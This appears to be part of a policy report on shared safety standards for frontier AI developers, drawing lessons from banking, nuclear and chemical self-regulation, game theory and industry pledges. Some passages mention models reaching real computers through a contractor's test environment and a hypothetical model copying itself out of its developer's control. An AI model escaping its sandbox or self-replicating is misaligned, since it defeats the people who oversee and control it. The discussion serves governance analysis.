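Any shared measurement procedure in AI could have the same problem. Fixing the computing budget and the number of trials would help, but developers could still get different answers because of choices the procedure didn't mention. Encouragingly, banks' answers on one fairly new type of model were closer together than in an earlier exercise, possibly because practice had matured. Repeating a comparison may therefore reduce the differences it reveals.

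The Committee wanted to keep some variation because it thought banks using identical models could make the financial system less stable, presumably because they would all misjudge the same risks. But too much variation would make capital ratios meaningless. The Committee proposed to fix more of the models' settings and to ban internal models for one kind of complex portfolio, where the results varied especially widely.

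That portfolio already had a floor, but it had not solved the problem. Although the floor was supposed to follow a standard calculation, all the participating banks used their own models to produce some of its inputs. As a result, the floor varied more from bank to bank than any other measure for these portfolios.

In 2017 the Committee agreed on a broader remedy, the output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the Committee's standardised method would give:

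Final risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own models' result) and (0.725 × standardised result)

Suppose three banks have identical assets, and the standardised method gives $100 billion for each. The figures are invented.

| Bank | Own models' result | Result after the floor | Minimum capital before | Minimum capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $72.5 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
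| B | $70 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |
| C | $90 billion | $90 billion | $7.2 billion | $7.2 billion |

Bank C originally needs 80% more capital than Bank A for the same assets, and with the floor it needs 24% more. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a lenient model without changing the cautious bank's requirement. But if Bank A's assets really were safer than the standardised method assumes, the floor would still raise its requirement, giving it less reason to choose safe assets.

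An AI developer's estimate of its own risk could have a similar limit. If the developer argued that its safeguards reduce the danger by 95%, the common core might give it credit for no more than, for example, 80% until an outsider confirmed the higher figure. This only works if the standard method doesn't depend on the developer's own judgement. The earlier banking floor was flawed because it depended on the banks' own judgement.

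Jurisdictions agreed on the output floor, but their rules still differ. *The Tower of Basel III*, by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, compares how jurisdictions have implemented eight areas of the reforms, including the floor, and finds material divergence in places. The EU is raising its floor in steps and will not reach 72.5% until 2030, seventeen years after the 2013 exercise. The EU's banking authority, the EBA, still compares banks' results on hypothetical portfolios, and its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) includes an assessment by the banks' supervisors.

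### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, still licensed plants and enforced the legal minimum. INPO set common objectives above that minimum in areas such as training, maintenance and management, and let each utility decide how to meet them.

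INPO checks the results through peer review. A team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and interviewing them, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives of the other utilities see the ratings, though the public doesn't, so a poor rating can embarrass a manager in front of people who know the industry well. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets them.

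The regulator, the NRC, is the last resort. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning report on its management, and the chairman and the president both left in early 1988. INPO can also bring the regulator in. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, says that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment. In one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

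Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of this system. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against them all. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews. He described the state of safety before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling, and concluded that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful and that INPO had been a powerful force for change.

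His evidence cannot easily separate INPO's effect from that of other changes after 1979, including the NRC's own rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to adopt such a programme at the same time. Researchers then have no similar firms outside it for comparison. An AI programme that all the leading developers joined at once would be just as hard to evaluate.

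The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought an industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members". It also noted that both industries need government permission to operate, and that no government body could match the companies' technical knowledge. But the nuclear industry had only 26 utilities at 66 sites, which made INPO's methods harder to transfer to oil. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any such organisation would supplement strong federal regulation.

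Confidential ratings have a disadvantage for the public, which has to trust that the system works. But confidentiality may also make the system work better, because an engineer will probably tell a visiting colleague more about a near miss if the conversation won't appear in a newspaper. AI developers also have a reason to keep some findings private, since a detailed account of a weakness may help someone exploit it. In the nuclear case, though, an outside regulator also monitored the same plants with its own inspectors.

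The international version has no such regulator. Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It works through regional centres, originally in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. This structure let operators from opposing sides of the Cold War share one peer review programme while keeping most of the work within their own region. Every plant still answers to a national regulator, but these regulators differ in strength and independence, and WANO cannot close a plant. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its members agreed to more frequent reviews, apparently because they thought the earlier arrangements were too weak.

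### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash surveyed trade associations' environmental codes and found that associations impose them in industries that the public considers inherently unsafe or unable to control themselves.

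The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices. These specified which activities a company had to carry out, but not what results it had to achieve. Under the pollution code, for instance, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that a member might satisfy this code by using less paper in its offices.

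Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far the companies could penalise one another.

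King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. American law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare Responsible Care members with non-members. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

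A raw total of emissions would be misleading, since some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity:

E = Σ_c (w_c × e_c)

Here e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that a facility emits in a year. The weight w_c is 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. This makes a pound of arsenic count as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

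They then estimated how much each facility would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure. A firm improved if its facilities' emissions fell, on average, relative to these estimates from one year to the next. Finally, they compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences in size, initial emissions, public visibility and concentration on chemicals.

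Members improved more slowly than non-members. At the level of whole firms, the difference was 0.045 points a year on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.014, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join.

King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than 2. They suggest that the programme may have helped reduce emissions more among non-members than members, perhaps because it directed public pressure at the companies that had not joined.

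The study's most cautious test compared each firm only with itself, to remove the effect of lasting differences between firms that the data did not capture. Members still appeared to improve more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little data. The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

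Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, and better than it is if those that join were going to improve anyway. They also thought some of the production data was unreliable.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examines 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a statistically similar plant outside the programme. The estimate uses factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect emissions at a given plant. For example, pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, and the programme would then apply to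 its plant in Louisiana too.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and appears in the news, while slightly higher emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention.

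The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Many critics had wanted this reform, but it had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible change in emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies might have missed a small benefit.

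The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. *Responsible Care*, a description by the certifier SRI Registrar, says that members have to show they have an effective management system. A company can have good procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. An AI audit that only confirmed that a developer follows its own safety framework would have the same weakness.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits. It also reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% as more facilities reported them. These figures come from the industry and include no comparison with non-members, so we cannot tell from them whether the programme caused the changes.

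Responsible Care apparently did protect reputations. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had its programme. An industry can therefore gain much of what it wants from a code without reducing its pollution any faster. King and Lenox distinguish between sharing an environment and sharing a reputation. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, so they have a direct reason to make their rules work. Chemical companies mainly had a reputation to protect, and they could do that by changing what people thought of them.

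### Which of these conditions do AI developers share?

| | Aviation | Banking | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the common rules | 193 states | 28 jurisdictions | 26 American utilities | About 180 American firms | 20 companies, under the Seoul commitments |
| Who can make a laggard pay | Other states | National supervisors | The regulator and the insurer | The association, in theory | No licensing regulator in the United States |
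| What outsiders can compare | Audit scores and notified differences | Capital ratios and test portfolios | Very little | Toxic emissions reported by law | Mostly what developers choose to publish |

Like nuclear utilities, AI developers are few enough to meet in one room, and each has enough at stake to care what the others do. But AI models are harder to count than nuclear plants and, unlike them, can be copied. A common core that covered only today's leading developers would miss a newcomer that caught up next year, or a company that retrained a downloaded model.

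AI developers' reputations also depend on one another, at least in part. When several developers' models reached real computers through one contractor's test environment, the incidents raised doubts about how the whole industry runs its tests. But AI developers compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited economic competition among nuclear operators, who could share lessons without losing customers. An AI developer might hope to gain customers from a competitor's accident, and it may hesitate to share a safety technique that also makes its product better.

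AI developers don't yet have settled measurements of the danger that a model adds. Researchers could detect Responsible Care's underperformance only because the law made every factory, member or not, report its emissions in the same terms. Nothing comparable exists for AI models, so an AI programme could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

Developers could still copy the banks' exercise. They could all receive the same file on an invented model, covering its test results, known weaknesses and planned release. Each would then report which thresholds the model crosses and what safeguards it would add. Any disagreement would come from the companies' frameworks or how they interpret them. The exercise would have been useful when three companies with similar wording on biological weapons reached different conclusions about their own models. It would not test how well developers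 measure real models, and a company might be more cautious about an invented model than about one it wanted to sell.

Developers also have no regulator like the NRC. In the United States, where most of them are based, no authority licenses frontier models, so no one can threaten to withdraw a licence. A peer-review body would need another way to penalise poor results. Insurers could charge more and large customers could refuse to buy, but both would need to see the ratings or at least a summary. INPO could keep its ratings confidential partly because the regulator could inspect the plants itself.

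The duty to notify differences depends least on these missing conditions. It needs a common text and someone to keep the register. A developer would state where its rules are stricter than the core, different in kind, or weaker, and give its reasons. Under this duty, Anthropic would have had to file a notice of a weaker rule when it dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026. Outsiders would not have had to compare two versions of a long document to find the change, and customers and other developers would have known at once that they could no longer rely on that part of the policy. The notice would not have stopped Anthropic from making the change, just as Article 38 does not stop a state from departing from a standard.

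Time to adapt may be the hardest condition for AI developers to do without. ICAO's 2013 paper proposed that no volume of its rules should change more than once a year, because states could not keep up, and the Basel Committee's output floor will take full effect in the EU thirteen years after it was agreed. In AI, the best models went from barely starting the simulated network attack to sometimes finishing it in under two years, although the later models also had larger budgets. A register with a 22-month delay would have described companies' rules for models that were already obsolete. AI developers would need to file notices within days and review the common tests several times a year, while keeping the underlying duties stable enough for companies to build into their work.

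## Why is agreement hard when no one is in charge?

Without a regulator to enforce it, a common core of safety standards will last only while each developer finds it worthwhile to comply. That depends on what the developer expects its competitors to do and how much it could gain by being less careful than they are.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between strict and lax safeguards. The payoffs here are invented and count everything a developer cares about, including its profits and the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each gets 4 if both are strict and 2 if both are lax. If only one is strict, it gets 0, because it pays for safeguards and loses customers but still faces much of the danger.

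The outcome turns on what a lax developer gets when the other is strict. Suppose first that it gets 3. Neither developer then wants to take advantage of the other, since being strict alongside a strict competitor is worth 4. But strictness is still a gamble. If p is the probability that the competitor is strict, the expected payoffs are:

Strict = 4p

Lax = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Being strict has the higher expected payoff when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which is when p, the chance that the competitor is strict, is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its competitor is equally likely to be strict or lax will therefore be lax, even though both would do best if both were strict. If each could see enough of the other's tests and safeguards to be confident that the other was strict, they could keep an agreement without anyone to punish violations.

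Now suppose the lax developer gets 5, perhaps because it reaches the market months earlier. Its expected payoff becomes 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p it would expect from being strict, however much it trusts its competitor. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the solution is enforcement. A penalty of 1.5 for laxity lowers the lax payoff to 0.5 + 3p, so being strict is better when p is above one half. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 3 to have the same effect, because the developer would expect to be penalised only half the time.

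An agreement also becomes more fragile as more developers join. If six developers each comply with an independent probability of 0.9, all six comply 53% of the time, and any one developer can count on all five others only 59% of the time. If one lax company is enough to spoil the result, 59% is below the two-thirds needed even in the milder game. To reach two-thirds, each competitor would have to comply about 92% of the time. The choices are not actually independent, because developers react to one another, and one company's lapse may make the rest less willing to comply.

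Frontier AI developers probably face both games. Common names for levels of danger are easy to adopt, and no company gains much by refusing them, so assurance should be enough. But a company may gain by refusing to delay a powerful model for months. OpenAI argued in November 2026 that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. A developer that automated AI research first might turn a short lead into a lasting one. Rules about delay will therefore probably need enforcement.

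### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the game above, both developers know what they would lose in a disaster and what would prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people know a danger point exists but not where it is. They designed the experiment with the climate in mind but did not tell the players.

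The 400 students, at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on chips for a common pool, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

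When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, the task was easy. By contributing 15 chips, each student would pay €6 and avoid losing €15. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it, including all ten that did not know exactly how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one student contributed far less than promised.

The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. They proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but contributed only about 79. Disaster was certain in 16 groups. The other four had at least an 80% chance of it, and it struck all four after a spinning wheel picked the threshold.

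The rules of the game explain the collapse. Once the pool is within the uncertain range, each additional €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also receives the 5 cents that every chip pays. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone wants chips in the pool even though each player expects to lose money by buying one.

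In a second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) varied the width of the range. Its theory predicted that cooperation would break down once the range was wider than about 16 chips. The last column below is calculated from the rules of the game.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid disaster (of 10) | Players who contributed at least what they pledged | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer |
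|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% | Up to €15.05, if it completes the pool |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% | €0.20 |

Cooperation failed between the second and third rows, where a chip becomes worth less to its buyer than it costs. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not make any group safe. If the same holds for AI, better measurement of dangerous capabilities may barely change how developers behave until it is very good.

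A later experiment gives a somewhat milder picture. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, so players could see what the others had done. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 reached it. Of the ten groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240, three contributed at least $120. Another ten groups started with the same wide range but learned halfway through that it was $108 to $132, and seven of them contributed at least $120. Players clearly contributed more after this warning, but with so few groups, the difference in success could be due to chance. Only two of the ten warned groups paid the $132 needed to be certain of reaching the threshold.

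In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that frontier AI has the same weakness, because developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond. These are two separate problems. Knowing other people's plans would not have prevented that group's failure in the 2012 game with the wide range, because a student who was certain that the other nine would buy all their chips could still save €11 by buying none, at an expected cost of only €4.

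The comparison with AI is loose. The students were anonymous and played once, whereas developers know each other and meet repeatedly, which should help. But the students knew the range, which developers don't, and could make up for each other's shortfalls. A careful developer cannot make up for a competitor whose model will help an attacker. AI may also have no single danger point, since the risk could rise steadily with capability.

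Developers can still agree on a line of their own, such as the first time a model completes the simulated network attack. Such a line makes violations easy to recognise. But crossing a line that people have drawn doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so people also have to impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for the climate and point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

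### Promises that depend on competitors

Some developers have written their distrust of competitors into their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard when a competitor has already released a model that poses a comparable risk. OpenAI reasons that a competitor's dangerous model without comparable safeguards would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

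Under the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a model. It may then lower its safeguards for that type of danger only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. Stelling and colleagues later warned that when several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, they could weaken their standards together. Each company that relaxed its standards would give the next a reason to do the same.

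OpenAI's conditions limit this danger but do not remove it. Suppose five developers have safeguards that block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases a model whose safeguards block 80%. If the five all had OpenAI's clause, each could argue for going down to 81%, and the share of dangerous requests that got through would rise from 1% to 19%. The condition about overall risk might forbid a cut that large, but each company would judge that for itself, and a series of smaller cuts could still pass. If the sixth developer then repaired its model, the other five would have the weakest safeguards in the industry, and the clause sets no condition for restoring them.

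Competitors' behaviour also affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Under the framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's three conditions do not apply to this step. These provisions may change in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

Anthropic once had a similar clause. Mengesha notes that it let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace.

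Whether this was a loss depends on which game the developers are playing. In the first game, an unconditional pledge is valuable because a competitor that believes it will be strict too. In the second, the competitor stays lax and gets 5, while the company that keeps its word gets 0. Anthropic's argument is based on something like the second game. If the first is closer to the truth, Anthropic gave up one of the few things that could have reassured its competitors. In either case, other developers have now learned that a company can revise its pledge after publishing it.

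OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge ten months later. This order fits the critics' worry, but it is weak evidence that one relaxation caused the other. Anthropic attributed its decision to competition in general, and OpenAI has since tightened some of its rules on internal testing.

### A registry of plans for a crisis

Clauses like these concern what a developer does before harm occurs. Mengesha thinks developers have paid far less attention to what they would do together if prevention failed, and calls this the coordination gap. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. No company's framework sets out how developers, cloud providers and governments should respond to this, so they might discuss it for the first time during the crisis.

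He blames incentives for the gap. Preparing for a crisis costs the company that does it, while everyone benefits. Vague plans are also useful to a company negotiating with regulators or watching its competitors, because they leave it free to change course.

He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard form, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps or conflicts. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted. Organisations with good plans could get easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and a company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit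 a bond.

A registry might have helped with the incidents that four developers had through the same contractor, Irregular. Each developer would have stated in advance whom it would warn if a test reached real computers, and someone could have noticed if none of the plans included the contractor's other customers.

In terms of the two games, filing plans would give assurance to developers that are willing to be strict if others are. It would do little about a developer that profits from laxity, unless the bond was large and held by somebody with authority over the company. Mengesha warns that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparation. He still thinks an imperfect registry soon is better than a perfect one later, and that a basic version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

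### Can developers govern themselves without a central authority?

Developers play the second game repeatedly, which can change its result. A developer that turns lax gains 1 in the first round. If its competitor then turns lax too and stays that way, the first developer loses 2 in every later round. Fear of retaliation could therefore keep both strict without outside enforcement. But they would have to notice laxity quickly, and a company that expected a permanent lead would not worry much about later rounds. Retaliation also serves the public poorly, because it leaves two lax developers instead of one.

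The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had solved problems of this kind by themselves. One example in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best places. They listed all the fishing spots, drew lots for them each September, and moved one spot along every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers ran the system without a government official, and monitoring took almost no effort because anyone who cheated would meet the person whose turn it was.

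Ostrom argued more broadly for polycentric governance, in which several independent centres make rules and adjust to one another without a common authority above them. The centres can try different rules and learn from each other. Her book also describes communities that failed, and she identified eight conditions that the lasting institutions tended to share. The right-hand column applies these conditions to frontier AI.

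| Ostrom's condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. The leading developers are known, but newcomers and downloaded models are harder to include |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Partly. Companies fit their frameworks to their own business, but nobody has agreed how to share the cost of delay |
| People affected by the rules help to change them | Developers do. Most of the people a disaster would harm do not |
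| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Weakly. Developers mostly test their own models and choose which outsiders to invite |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations | Not among the developers themselves |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No recognised body settles disputes about thresholds or test results |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Partly. Governments encouraged the Seoul commitments, but competition law limits what companies may agree |
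| Layers of organisation for larger problems | Emerging, through company frameworks, an industry forum, and national and regional rules |

Frontier AI is weakest on monitoring, penalties and dispute resolution, and the games suggest that the first two matter most. Developers could set up all three without a world regulator. For example, they could agree that a confirmed violation leads first to a private warning, then a public notice, and then the loss of shared safety information.

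Two differences make Ostrom's cases less reassuring for AI. The fishers of Alanya risked their own catch, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. The fishers also spent about ten years on trial and error. Mengesha observes that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because mistakes could be too severe and events could move too fast. He still favours a polycentric start, with national registries, agreements between two countries, or groups of developers. These would need compatible procedures so that they could join up later, but compatible procedures are easier to achieve than identical rules.

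### Developers outside the agreement

Any of these arrangements could leave out important developers. The three Chinese developers that made the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework by December 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 revision also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

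Other developers cannot tell from a company's promise to test what result would make it act. The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Their framework of July 2025 has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, much the same dangers as the American frameworks. The two organisations offer it as a model for other developers and it does not bind them, but a common core could map its lines to shared thresholds, much as it would OpenAI's or Google's.

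Chinese companies also take part in at least some discussion of common rules. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), alongside researchers from Cambridge and SaferAI. The report calls for comparable safety tests, checks on whether companies keep their commitments, and joint incident reporting. It does not represent any company's position, so it is evidence that people at these companies are willing to discuss common rules, but not that the companies would accept a particular threshold.

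Open weights are a harder problem because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so any penalty has to work before release. Governments are poorly prepared for this. Of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

An agreement among the leading developers could still be worth having, depending on how far behind the open models are. If a downloadable model gains a dangerous hacking ability a year after the first restricted model, software makers have a year to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit, but a one-month gap would leave them little time. The members would also have to decide what happens when the gap closes, because marginal-risk clauses would then let all of them relax their safeguards at once. A common core could require them to wait until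 an independent reviewer confirmed that the open model was equally dangerous and that relaxing safeguards would add little risk.

Outsiders may join an agreement if staying out would leave them worse off. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a country will want to take part in the ozone treaty if it would lose more from trade restrictions than it would gain by free riding, and if it trusts that others will take part too. For AI, large customers and governments could refuse to buy from developers that do not meet the common core. This would put the most pressure on companies that sell access to their models. A company that gives away its model weights has fewer sales to lose, so the pressure might have to come from its suppliers of chips and computing power.

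## Can the developers write common standards themselves?

Somebody has to write a common core, keep it current and decide what happens when a company falls short. By December 2026, developers had joined or planned several bodies and pledges that cover parts of this work.

| Body or pledge | Companies | What they have agreed or plan to do | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | Publish common practices and share information | None known |
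| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | None |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Develop and follow common technical standards | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |

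Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all four. Nothing in the table can yet force a company to change a threshold, run a particular test or hold back a model.

### The Frontier Model Forum and other voluntary efforts

The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports cover risk thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment. They describe members' practices and where these are converging, so a member that ignores a report breaks no rule. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had also agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying new abilities in their models.

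The agreement is useful, but outsiders can't easily tell how well it works. All four developers whose models reached real computers through the contractor Irregular belonged to the Forum. They may have warned one another privately, but the public learned about the cases one at a time.

Other groups are involving more outsiders in writing standards. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an ANSI-accredited committee is developing a framework for the whole process of managing frontier AI risks and has invited industry, government, academics and civil society to take part. The Appia Foundation is working on open specifications for assessment, which could help two auditors check the same thing in the same way. But neither group can make a developer adopt its work.

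The Paris call contains the broadest promises. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies and six governments agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The companies promised to follow common technical standards, most of which do not exist yet, so the pledge's value will depend on how good those standards are.

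On 4 December, King Charles III presented another set of principles, the Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) adds that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. A developer could endorse them without changing its safety framework.

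### The White House Accord

President Trump and the six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists its four layers: each company promises to set up internal controls that track its models' abilities, create a team for this work, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the team. The signatories also promised to meet regularly about standards.

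The Accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, set some at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's account. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce a process for introducing its controls, including controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

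An auditor hired in December may have nothing to audit against until the end of January. The standards are also internal, and the White House's account mentions no requirement that the six companies adopt the same ones, so six auditors could approve six different sets of controls. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

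Still, the Accord targets governance, where SaferAI found the largest gap between typical and best practice. An audit team and a board committee would add substantial oversight at companies that have little internally. The Accord could make the signatories' internal decision-making more similar, though their thresholds and tests would still differ as much as before.

### The planned standards authority

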